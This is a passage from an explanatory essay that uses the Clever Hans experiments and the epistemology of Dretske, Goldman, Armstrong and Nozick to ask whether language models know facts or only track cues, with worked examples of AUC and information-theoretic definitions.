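# When does an AI system know a fact, and when does it only respond to a cue?

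## The difference between registering a cue and knowing a fact

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by watching the person who questioned him. In 1904 crowds watched his owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, give him sums. Hans tapped out his answers with his right forefoot and stopped when the questioner made a small movement of the head. He also seemed to read, spell, tell the time and pick out musical notes, but he could do none of these things, nor could he do arithmetic.

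The same doubt now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model may answer correctly because it knows a fact, or because its input contains a cue, a feature that usually accompanies the fact but can occur without it. As long as the cue and the fact occur together, nobody can tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

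### How Pfungst tested the horse

Hans's performances were not a fraud, though that was the obvious explanation. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks in September 1904 and found none. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans would answer other people when his owner was away. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then led a longer investigation in October and November, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

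In the first group of tests in *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Shown a card with a number on it, the horse Hans tapped the number correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 when nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in Hans's ear, so that only Hans heard both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, then 29 of 31 when the men repeated each sum after both had learned the total. They mixed the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the failures.

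In one series of tests, Hans had to tap the day of the week for a given date. He got 4 out of 14 right, slightly better than expected, although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper, however, was standing nearby and knew them. Hans failed on more distant dates, for which the keeper could not work out the day. Keeping the answers from the questioner was evidently not enough to rule out cues, since the keeper could also supply them.

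These tests did not show how the answer reached the horse. So Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and stood to one side, where the horse could hear him but not see him. The questioner knew the answer this time, and only the horse's view of him changed. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. In another 11 trials, he strained so hard to look round that nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner, and he was right in 18% of those. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, 39 of the 108 trials were doubtful in this way, and Hans got 72% of the doubtful ones right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as if Hans did not need to see the questioner.

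Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, a questioner would lean forward a little to see the hoof, which prompted Hans to start tapping. When the count reached the number the questioner expected, he would jerk his head up very slightly without noticing, and Hans would stop. Pfungst tested this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials had similar results. Hans even started tapping when Pfungst had asked him nothing and was only bending down to write a note.

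### Five claims about a system and a fact

Hans had a very good connection with the right answers, as long as someone who knew them stood in view. To judge how much that connection amounts to, it helps to separate five claims, each stronger than the one before. The claims concern a state of a system, such as a pattern of activity in a brain or a computer, and an underlying fact that a cue indicates.

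1. The state varies with the cue. The system *registers* the cue.
2. An observer can decode the fact from the state. The system *encodes* the fact, whether or not it does anything with it.
3. The system *uses* the state: changing the state changes the system's behaviour in the way the fact would predict.
4. The state is about the fact and not about the cue. The system *represents* the fact, and so it can be wrong about it.
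5. The system believes the fact and *knows* it.

Hans satisfies claim 1, since something in him plainly varied with the questioner's head movements. He also satisfies claim 2. A child who had never learned to add could have read the sums off the horse's taps and been right 29 times in 31, and whatever state in Hans made his foot stop carried the same information. As for claim 3, Pfungst could not intervene in the horse's brain, but he could change what the horse saw, and the tapping changed with it. When Pfungst delayed the head jerk until the 14th tap for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14 times, as would a horse that believed the sum was 14. A successful intervention can therefore support claim 3 without establishing claim 4. The evidence against Hans was that he followed the cue even when it no longer matched the correct answer, 7.

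The middle three claims correspond fairly closely to conditions that philosophers place on representation. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, lists an information condition (the state reliably carries information about the feature), a use condition (the information guides what the system does) and a capacity for error. For neural networks, researchers usually test the information condition with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's internal states.

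The capacity for error is the hardest to explain. As Millière and Buckner note, the usual solution appeals to function, so that a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to detect. For example, a frog has a neural state that was selected to detect flies, and it misfires when a bee occasionally sets it off. If the state were instead about whatever sets it off, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog would never make a mistake.

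Hans is an awkward case for the remedy. Von Osten rewarded him with bread and carrot for stopping at the right number, but in training the right number and the jerk of the head came together. The rewards may equally well have selected a state for detecting the number or one for detecting the jerk. A defender of Hans could therefore say that the state's function was to mark the right number and that Pfungst merely fooled the horse, as the bee fools the frog. This seems wrong, partly because Hans, as far as Pfungst could judge, never looked at the objects he was supposed to count. But the reply deserves consideration, and anyone could also use it to defend a language model that learned its answers from examples in which cue and fact always went together.

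### What knowledge requires

Claim 5 takes the argument into epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Most epistemologists accept that nobody can know something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example that people may be sure that 84 is a prime number, but they cannot know it. Most also accept that being right by luck is not enough for knowledge. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a card player named Dylan likes jacks, so he comes to believe that the top card of a shuffled pack of 32 is the jack of hearts. He is right, but he had only one chance in 32, and hardly anyone would say that he knew. Almost all philosophers agreed on this point until this century, when a few began to question it.

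*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a person can have good reasons for a true belief and still not know it. This rules out the natural definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of either fact. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't know it, because he inferred it from the coins in Jones's pocket, while the coins in his own pocket make it true.

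Philosophers have proposed many repairs since then, and none has won wide acceptance. Some even dispute that knowledge requires belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from Colin Radford in which a man called Albert takes a quiz on English history, thinks he is guessing, and correctly gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. He gets most of the other questions right too. Radford held that Albert once learned these dates and still knows them, although he does not believe his answers. Others reply that he tacitly believes them, or that such a hesitant answer does not express knowledge. The dispute matters for AI because a system might reliably give correct answers without having anything that looks much like conviction.

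Hans got 29 sums out of 31 right, which nobody does by guessing, so he was not lucky in the way that Dylan was. To deny that he knew the sums, we have to say either that he depended on a less obvious kind of luck, since someone who knew the answer had to stand where he could see them, or that he had no beliefs about sums at all. The second explanation seems better for a horse, but the choice is harder for a language model that can also state the sum in words and explain it.

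### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are roughly words, while tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of an Einstein paper.

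The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's list based on the tokens before it. The lists a layer computes are the model's activations. At the start, the list for "it" is the same in every sentence. Some layers later, the list may carry information about which earlier noun "it" refers to. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. In the textbook's illustration, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

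A model also answers questions by predicting the next token. If the text so far is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token and "Darwin" a likely one after that, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Experimenters often compare the probabilities of two possible answers without having the model write anything. To find out whether a model classes a sentence as favourable, Jurafsky and Martin suggest giving it the sentence followed by an unfinished statement about its sentiment, and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more likely continuation. If "positive" had a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.2, "positive" would be three times as likely, and an experimenter could use that ratio as a graded score. The readout is the step from the final activations to an answer.

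Whatever a model learned in training is in its weights. A prompt, the text that a user gives the model, changes the model's activations but not its weights. Anything the model has picked up about the current conversation, such as that the question comes from an exam, can only be in the activations, so researchers look for it there.

Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of words of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but is poor at following instructions. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, then adjust it towards the responses that human judges rank higher. Many now add a round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on reasoning problems. A post-trained model may therefore answer differently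 from its base model even when the two contain much the same information, because post-training can change how the model uses that information to produce an answer.

### AUC, and three meanings of "sensitivity"

Many of the experiments on language models report their results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose a detector gives every statement a score, with higher scores meant to indicate truth. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A figure well below 0.5 means that the scores still carry information about truth, but in reverse order.

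An AUC can mislead in two ways. First, it doesn't reflect how rare positive cases are. A detector that catches 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest can have an AUC above 0.9, but if only 10 cases in 1,000 are positive, it will raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Second, an AUC applies only to the examples used to calculate it. If all the true statements in a collection happened to be shorter than all the false ones, a detector that measured only sentence length could have a perfect AUC of 1. A high AUC for a network's internal states is therefore evidence for claim 2 but doesn't settle claims 3 to 5.

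Writers on these questions use the word "sensitivity" for three different things. Most often it means response to a cue or feature, as when Millière and Buckner call a model's predictions sensitive to the structure of a sentence. In signal detection theory, the statistical study of how observers tell a signal from noise, it means how well an observer separates the two, however ready the observer is to say yes. A guard who raises the alarm at every sound misses no burglars but has no sensitivity in this sense. The AUC is one way to measure it. Hans was sensitive to head movements in both senses, since he reacted accurately from as far as three and a half metres to jerks that most onlookers could not see from close by. The third meaning is the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition on knowledge, which requires that a person would not believe the thing if it were false. This is also called the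 tracking condition, a name less likely to cause confusion.

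## Philosophical arguments: seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

A person can respond to a duck without realizing that it is a duck. Someone who glimpses one across a pond at dusk may turn her head to follow it but take it for driftwood. She sees the duck without seeing that it is a duck. The American philosopher Fred Dretske worked on this difference for much of his career. Philosophers now call seeing a thing "simple seeing" and seeing that something is so "epistemic seeing."

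Epistemic seeing requires more than simple seeing. According to *Simple Remembering* (Schwartz, 2022), if you see that Ava is waving, then she really is waving, and you believe and know that she is. What you see is also something that can be true or false, and you must have the concept of waving to have the belief. Simple seeing requires only that the object look some way to you and look different from its surroundings. It can still occur with belief, since most people who see a duck in good light also see that it is a duck.

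### Dretske's arguments for simple seeing

A man can see his aunt and take her for a mannequin or a hologram. He still sees her, whatever he believes about her. If seeing her required a particular belief about her, some other belief should be incompatible with seeing her, and Dretske thought none was.

He also appealed to animals. A mouse under the bed may hear a piano being played as well as a person does, but the mouse presumably has no concept of a piano and so cannot believe that anyone is playing one. If the mouse and the person share a way of hearing, that way of hearing doesn't require the concept. The argument depends on the assumption that they do share one. As Schwartz concedes, if the two experiences overlap only a little, concepts may still shape the rest of the human one.

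Other cases involve attention. You can run your eyes along a friend's bookshelves and see every book while forming beliefs about only a few. You can look for a cufflink in a drawer, see it among the other things, and fail to find it. The best evidence of this kind comes from experiments George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed a block of letters for a fraction of a second, and his subjects could name only three or four. But when he indicated a row with a tone just after the letters disappeared, they could name the letters in whichever row he chose. They must have had information about the whole block, although they formed beliefs about only a small part of it.

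The philosopher Michael Tye objected that seeing a group is not the same as seeing each member. He argued that if you stare at a plus sign with a row of bars beside it and can't pick out the fifth bar, you don't see that bar. Schwartz replies that you may look at each book in turn, see it distinctly, and still form no belief about most of them, so Dretske's cases don't depend on blur.

Demircioğlu (2017), in *Dretske on non-epistemic seeing*, makes a more damaging point by separating two claims that Dretske conflated. The first is that we can see things for which we have no concepts, like the mouse with the piano. The second is that we can see things we do not even notice, which is a stronger claim because noticing takes much less than having a concept. Dretske held that a person sees every object that stands out from its surroundings in her visual field, whether or not she notices it. Demircioğlu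 argues that "visual field" here cannot mean the field as she experiences it, so seeing without noticing is only being visually confronted with an object. The claim is then true but trivial, because nobody denies that this happens, not even philosophers who think that all real seeing involves belief.

The objection does not apply to the mouse. A defender of Dretske could also point out that Sperling's subjects did more than have letters in front of their open eyes, since they could report any row on request. It is harder to say whether they experienced the letters they did not report. Dretske would not have credited a camera with simple seeing merely because it was pointed at a duck, since he thought that only a system capable of knowing could see without knowing.

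There is less dispute about the other half of the distinction. Dretske and, more recently, Timothy Williamson hold that seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it, just as, in Williamson's comparison, being red is a way of being coloured. If someone watches Ava wave but does not believe it, because they have good reason to think they are looking at a film, both philosophers would deny that this person sees that Ava is waving. If they are right, anyone who writes that a system "sees that" something is so has already credited it with knowledge, and cannot use the seeing as evidence that the system knows.

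### A definition of information that allows no error

Dretske wanted an account of knowledge on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things. A person who sees a half-full wine bottle in good light does not need reasons to know that there is wine left, he thought, although Wilfrid Sellars had demanded that a knower be able to give them. Dretske put information in their place. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

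P(s is F | r, k) = 1, but P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The fact is certain given the signal and k together, but not given k alone. For example, if you already know that a chess knight must have moved to one of two squares, the news that it is not on the first carries the information that it is on the second. Someone who doesn't know there are only two possibilities learns less from the same news.

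Nothing can therefore carry the information that s is F unless s is F. For Dretske, false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. The connection between the state and the fact must also be lawful. If every sphere in a room happened to be plastic, a state that depended on a thing's being spherical would not carry the information that the thing was plastic.

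On this account, perceptual knowledge is belief caused by information. In Dretske's example, a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again, so the pattern carries the information that he has arrived. If the pattern makes you believe he has arrived, you know it. But if any knock would have made you believe it, and someone else could have been knocking, you don't know it, even though your friend is at the door and used the agreed signal, because the information in the pattern reached you without causing your belief.

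Two of Dretske's three reasons for requiring a probability of 1, rather than 0.9 or 0.99, concern what happens when probabilities are combined. Suppose the threshold were 0.9 and a signal gave each of two independent facts a probability of 0.91. The signal would carry the information that each fact held, but not that both did, because 0.91 × 0.91 is only about 0.83. Dretske found this unacceptable. The other reason concerns copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, as a photocopy of a photocopy still carries the original text. But with a probability of 0.91 at each step, the probability of A given C can fall below 0.9, so the information would be lost even though each step met the threshold.

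His third reason comes from an example. A bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, and somebody draws a ball without showing it to you. It is probably red, but you don't know that it is, so he sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is red. A higher probability doesn't change this. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, you still don't know before the draw that your ticket will lose.

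Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary published with Dretske's summary, objected that this definition applies only to an idealised world. Every real Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, yet it would be absurd to say that an experiment with one conveys no information. Physicists have reported their measurements with standard errors since about the middle of the nineteenth century. Dretske had written that a boiler attendant who consults a pressure gauge knows the pressure, but Suppes answered that the attendant knows the reading at most. Suppes also accepted the arithmetic, because he thought that we should be more sceptical of a conclusion the more separate pieces of evidence it depends on, and that information does decay as people copy it.

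Suppes is surely right about how scientists use the word "information". But he answered only two of the three reasons, leaving out the bag of balls, which concerns knowledge most directly.

Dretske had expected the objection that no probability in the real world is ever 1. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or the resistance of its leads could change. Engineers treat such things as fixed when they work out what the needle indicates. Dretske called them channel conditions and gave their failure a probability of 0. He compared this to calling a refrigerator empty although it is full of air molecules. Goldman (1976) similarly proposed that to know something is to be able to tell its truth from the relevant alternatives, not from every logical possibility. This approach deals with springs that might one day snap, but it helps less with the Geiger counter, whose false clicks are part of its normal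 operation.

### A doorbell with a faulty wire

Suppose someone presses a house's doorbell button once on each of 100 evenings out of 1,000, and the bell rings each time and never otherwise. Before any sound, the probability that someone will press the button on a given evening is 0.1. Given a ring, the probability that someone has pressed it is 1. The ring therefore carries the information that someone pressed the button, and so does the sound that reaches the resident in the kitchen.

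If a worn wire also sets off the bell on 10 of the other 900 evenings, the bell rings on 110 evenings in all. Someone pressed the button on 100 of them, so the probability of a press, given a ring, falls to 100/110, or about 0.91. Suppes would say that the ring is still very informative, since it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91. By Dretske's definition, the ring no longer carries the information that someone pressed the button, even on the 100 evenings when someone did. The resident who goes to the door is usually right that someone pressed the button, but she never knows it from the ring, whereas her neighbour, whose wire is sound, knows it from an identical chime.

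That seems harsh, but most people would say the same about someone who trusted a clock that happened to be right. The difference between the two women lies in which errors could realistically occur in each house, not in their heads. A system can therefore carry a piece of information in one environment and stop carrying it in another without itself changing.

It is hard to say which possibilities count. Scarantino grants that intact wires may be a channel condition but points out that naughty children press doorbells and run away. If they account for 20 of the 100 presses, then even with a perfect wire, the probability that a visitor is at the door, given a ring, is only 80/100. This possibility is not far-fetched, and most signals of practical interest have some equivalent of it. Dretske admitted that what we treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, but he thought the same was true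 of our ordinary judgements about knowledge.

### Analog and digital coding

Even a doorbell that works perfectly does not know that a visitor is at the door. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, explains what else knowledge requires, using the terms "analog" and "digital" in an unusual sense. A signal carries a piece of information about something in digital form if it carries no more specific information about that thing. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries its information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows the cup's shape and colour and roughly how much coffee there is.

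Dretske models the step from seeing a thing to seeing that something is so with a speedometer connected to a set of tones. The car can go at any whole-number speed from 0 to 99 miles per hour. The lowest tone sounds from 0 to 14, the next from 15 to 24, the third from 25 to 49 and the highest from 50 to 99, so that a learner driver can hear which gear to use. At 43 miles per hour, the needle picks out one of 100 speeds. If all are equally likely, that is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. The third tone narrows the 100 speeds only to 25, which is log₂ (100/25), or 2 bits. Dretske considers the loss of the other 4.6 bits essential, because the device sorts speeds into kinds by treating speeds such as 32 and 43 alike. In his view, a computer program that can match only an exact copy of a letter A hasn't recognised anything. To recognise the letter, it must ignore differences in size,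 slant and typeface.

On this picture, perception delivers information in analog form, and belief extracts a little of it in digital form. If you glance at a playground, you may see all 27 children but believe only that there were a lot of them. A sharp-eyed child may get more visual information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, but only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. The child lacks a way to pick that information out. A researcher who could record from her visual system might train a probe to tell daffodils from tulips before she had learned to do so herself. In the terms used for Hans, her visual system encodes the fact, but she does not know it.

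On Dretske's account, knowledge requires sorting, but sorting isn't enough. He did not think the speedometer with its tones knew how fast the car was going. Among other things, it can't learn, and learning also has a second role in his account.

### How a state acquires a function and fails at it

Dretske defined information as something that cannot be false. Since beliefs can be false, a belief cannot simply be a state that carries information. He proposed that a belief is a state whose function is to carry information, even if it sometimes fails to. For example, a patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at that place because map-makers use blue ink to represent water. If a careless map-maker puts blue ink where there is only desert, the patch still means water, so the map is wrong.

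Dretske thought that states of the brain acquire such jobs through learning, without anyone assigning them. An adult shows a child birds and things that aren't birds, and corrects her mistakes, until a state of her brain responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. That state then has the job of marking birds. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same state has occurred in response to something that isn't a bird, and she has wrongly represented the aeroplane as one.

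When two properties always go together in the lessons, it is hard to tell which one the child has learned to recognize. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample she learns to call "water" also contains oxygen, and we need a reason to say that her new concept is of water and not of oxygen. Dretske's answer was to test her on things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust or air. She won't call them water. Her concept depends on which properties of the samples cause her response, not on everything that was true of them.

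This also answers the defender of Clever Hans who says that Pfungst merely fooled the horse. Hans stopped tapping because of the jerk of the questioner's head, not because he had reached the right number. But this answer may prove too much. The child says "bird" because of the pattern of light that reaches her eyes and, before that, the look of the thing. The same reasoning seems to imply that her concept is of bird-like patterns of light.

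### The toad and the distality problem

Philosophers usually discuss this worry with a simpler animal. A toad snaps at small dark shapes that move in the right way, which are normally worms or other prey. When a worm crawls past, light from it forms a worm-shaped image on the toad's retina, which causes activity in the optic nerve and then in a group of midbrain cells labeled T5(2). In ordinary conditions the cells respond as regularly to the image as to the worm, yet it seems natural to say that they represent the worm. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, uses the term "distality problem" for the question of why the state should be about the distant object and not about some nearer link in this chain. He distinguishes this question from the dispute about what the toad represents the object as. Candidates include a worm, something to eat, and a small long thing moving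 lengthwise, all of which presuppose that the state is about something out in the world.

An appeal to function does not settle the matter by itself. A mechanism that evolved to activate the cells in response to worms also evolved to activate them in response to worm-shaped images, because it responds to worms by responding to such images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes the same problem in Dretske's example of certain sea bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud where they can live. If a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up and die. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets have worked perfectly and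 the bacteria were unlucky.

One group of answers makes the notion of function more precise. For Ruth Millikan, a signal represents the condition that must hold for the system using it to do its job in the normal way. A frog's snapping mechanism exists to feed the frog, and neither light nor retinal images can feed it, so the signal must correspond to food. Karen Neander instead looks at how the signal arises. The visual system evolved to respond to the image as a means of responding to the object, so the signal is about the object. Both accounts make the signal about something outside the eye, but they disagree about what counts as an error. When a frog snaps at a small dark pellet, Millikan has to say that its visual state is wrong, because the pellet is not food. On Neander's account, the state is correct, because it represents only something small, dark and moving.

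Other answers rely on a system having several routes to the same fact. Dretske first considered an animal that can detect something in two ways. In Garson's explanation, a kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either would put it in the same internal state. Because either one produces the state, the state cannot be about the sight alone or the sound alone. The snake is what the two have in common. A critic can reply that the state is about "snake-like sight or snake-like sound". Dretske answered that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat learns to associate a smell with rattlesnakes, the list of signs grows, so no fixed list describes what the state is about throughout the rat's life.

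Peter Schulte appeals to perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable feature of an object while the stimulation varies. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it flies towards you, though its image on the retina grows quickly. A state that tracks the ball and not the image is more plausibly about the ball. Here too, a critic can combine all the images that would produce the state into one disjunctive cause, so Schulte has to add a rule that prefers the less disjunctive cause. Garson finds the rule ad hoc. He also thinks that constancy is only a special case of Dretske's many routes, and that learning deals with the long list of images without an extra rule.

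One objection to Garson's preference for learning is that a learning requirement seems to imply that an innate sense could never misrepresent anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Philosophers still dispute whether learning solves the problem even for animals that can learn. But all these writers look for a state that keeps tracking the object when the nearer links in the chain change, and an experimenter can look for one too.

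### Why correlation alone does not settle what a state is about

Some philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to explain representation without functions. They drop Dretske's demand for a probability of 1 and say that a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical connection with. This allows for occasional mistakes and is close to how researchers interpret neurons. Artiga and Sebastián raise four objections to this view in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*.

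One problem concerns frequent error. Predators avoid droneflies, which are harmless, because they look like honeybees. Suppose that 40 of every 100 such insects are bees and 60 are droneflies, and that a predator's bee-detecting state occurs in response to 60% of each. The state will then occur 24 times for bees and 36 times for droneflies. When it occurs, the insect has a 0.6 probability of being a dronefly and a 0.4 probability of being a bee, so the theory has trouble saying that the state represents bees. But a predator would have no reason to avoid an insect that it represented as a harmless dronefly. Its behaviour makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous". It would also be odd if killing some bees could change what the predator's state was about.

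Their second objection is the distality problem again. The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds strongly to faces. It presumably correlates at least as strongly with the earlier brain activity that a face sets off, and with things that merely look like faces, since people detect faces through that activity and by how faces look. If a state represented whatever it correlated with most strongly, the region would represent its own input. The theory also allows only one state to represent each thing, although a visual network and an auditory one may both represent the path of the same moving object. Finally, almost everything carries information about its causes, so information cannot explain why some states represent something and most do not.

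Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding functions to the theory, or replacing information with them. They admit that this raises the question of what information would then contribute. Correlations can still serve as evidence despite the objections, but the objections limit what a probe's score can establish. A state may predict a cue better than it predicts the fact and still have the function of representing the fact.

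### Varying the cue and the fact separately

Dretske's use of rust and air to separate water from oxygen suggests a general test. The first step is to change the cue while keeping the fact the same. We could show the child water in a tumbler, in a puddle, and with blue dye in it. If she says "water" only when it is clear and in a tumbler, she depends on the tumbler or the clearness. Pfungst changed the cue when he delayed the jerk of his head, and Hans kept tapping past the right answer.

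The second variation changes the fact and keeps the cue, for example by filling the tumbler with clear vinegar. If the child hesitates because of the smell, she has some way of telling besides that cue. The test can't keep every cue, though, because people learn about the world only through cues. Even a chemist would fail if an experimenter removed the water but kept every sign of it. Dretske makes the same point about a man who sees Jimmy come through the door when it might have been his twin brother, Johnny. A fair test keeps the suspected cue fixed and leaves the system some other evidence of the change. Researchers have applied both variations to language models that may know when someone is testing them.

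These results need careful interpretation. A system that still follows the fact when one cue changes may be relying on another cue that the experimenter hasn't thought of, as Hans did when his keeper stood nearby. A system that follows the cue may still represent the fact but make a mistake. Suppose the child calls the vinegar "water". Either she means water and is mistaken, or she means something like "clear liquid" and is right. If she takes the word back after tasting the vinegar, she probably meant water. If she grimaces but still calls it water, she probably meant clear liquid.

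## Philosophical arguments: whether reliable response is enough for knowledge

A child might correctly tell water from vinegar in any test without knowing how she does it or whether anyone should trust her. Reliabilist philosophers would say she knows there is water in the glass, because she has a reliable way of telling. Their opponents think knowledge also requires being able to give reasons for a claim, or at least understanding it.

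### Armstrong's thermometer and Henry's barn

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong came to the idea of reliability through an ancient puzzle about reasons. If knowing something requires reasons, and you must know those reasons too, then each reason needs another. The online article *David M. Armstrong* (2012) reprints passages from his 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* on theories that stop this regress with beliefs that need no reasons. According to these theories, which Armstrong called "externalist", such a belief is knowledge if it stands in the right natural relation to the fact, whether or not the believer is aware of the relation.

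Armstrong argued that a fact can cause someone to believe it without giving them knowledge. Causation seems to explain ordinary cases, such as when the heat of a room makes people believe that the room is hot. But Armstrong imagined a man so deranged that almost any strong stimulus makes him believe he is hearing a certain kind of sound. One day the stimulus happens to be that sound. The fact has caused his belief, but he doesn't know it. Armstrong thought that only a requirement of reliability could exclude this case, and that it made the causal requirement unnecessary.

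Armstrong held that knowledge without inference is a true belief connected to its fact as a good thermometer's reading is connected to the temperature. The laws of nature ensure that if the thermometer reads 20 degrees, the room is at 20. A thermometer stuck at 20 is right only when the room happens to be at 20, which corresponds to a belief that is true by luck. Someone who truly believes that a thing c has a property J knows it if they also have some property H such that anyone with H who believed that c was J would be right. H might be having normal eyesight and looking at c in daylight. Armstrong's chapter *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* (1973) adds that H must not be so specific that the situation could never recur. Otherwise, a lucky guess would count as knowledge, because we could describe the guesser in such detail that nobody else would ever fit the description.

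Alvin Goldman defended a causal theory of knowledge in 1967 but abandoned it in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, the 1976 paper that proposed the test of relevant alternatives. Goldman describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside with his son and naming the things they see, including a barn. The barn is real and Henry sees it clearly. But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have mistaken any of them for a barn. Most people would say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, but Goldman expected them to take this back once they heard about the fakes.

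Henry's evidence is the same with or without the fakes, and a real barn causes his belief either way. So neither the traditional definition nor the causal theory explains why people change their minds about whether he knows. Goldman's explanation is that the fakes make it a relevant possibility that Henry is looking at one, and he couldn't tell it from a real barn. He is in the same position as the woman whose doorbell has a faulty wire.

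Goldman did not say how near the fakes must be. He wondered whether it would matter if they were all in Sweden, and was inclined to think that the meaning of "know" leaves this open. In 1979 he changed the form of the theory, keeping the demand for justification that Armstrong had dropped and saying that a justified belief is one produced by a reliable process.

### The tracking condition

Robert Nozick tried to define the right connection without a list of relevant alternatives. As Zalabardo (2017) explains in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, Nozick's 1981 theory requires that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false (the tracking condition) and would believe it if it were true. Henry fails the tracking condition, since a fake might well have stood where the barn stands.

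Zalabardo prefers to put this in terms of probability, following Sherrilyn Roush. We want the probability that Henry does not believe there is a barn, given that there isn't one. A place without a barn either has a fake or is visibly empty, so

When there is no barn, there is either a fake barn or an empty field. The probability of not believing there is a barn is then the average of the probabilities in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is: P(no belief | no barn) = P(no belief | fake) × P(fake | no barn) + P(no belief | empty) × P(empty | no barn).

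Suppose Henry mistakes every fake for a barn but never mistakes an empty field for one. Then P(no belief | fake) is 0 and P(no belief | empty) is 1, so the sum equals P(empty | no barn). If 90 of every 100 barnless places he might have been looking at have a fake, the sum is 0.1, and he fails badly. If only one in 100 does, the sum is 0.99.

The philosopher Robert Brandom doubts that such probabilities have definite values. He imagines a county with one real barn and 999 fakes, in a state whose other 99 counties have only real barns. Most barns in the rest of the country are fake, but most barns in the world are real. Someone who identifies barns by sight is therefore unreliable in the county and the country but reliable in the state and the world, and Brandom thinks the facts don't determine which of these areas is the right one for judging reliability.

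Zalabardo answers that we don't have to draw a border, because every fake counts in proportion to how likely the person was to be standing in front of it. The 999 nearby fakes therefore matter a great deal, and fakes on another continent hardly matter. This seems a sensible way to account for distance. But Zalabardo also holds that the laws of nature alone fix the probabilities, and it is hard to see how those laws could make Henry more likely to be in front of one barn than another.

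Roush had raised a related difficulty about a palaeontologist who knows that a dinosaur called Bob was a vegetarian. She might have become a carpenter or a taxi driver instead, so if we hold only the laws fixed, she was very unlikely to believe anything about Bob, even if he was a vegetarian. Zalabardo therefore asks how many times more likely she is to believe it if it is true than if it is false. The chance of her becoming a carpenter lowers both probabilities but does not change their ratio. For Henry, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, when there are many fakes and 1/0.01, or 100, when there are few.

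Saul Kripke found that Nozick's condition absurdly implies that someone can know that a building is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn. Suppose that Henry is looking at a red barn, and that nobody can make a convincing fake barn in red. If there were no red barn there, he would not believe that there was one, so he can know that it is a red barn. But if there were no barn there, he might be looking at a fake of another colour and believe that it was a barn, so he does not know that it is a barn. The condition is still a good way to detect luck, but it is a poor definition of knowledge.

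### Sellars, Brandom and the parrot

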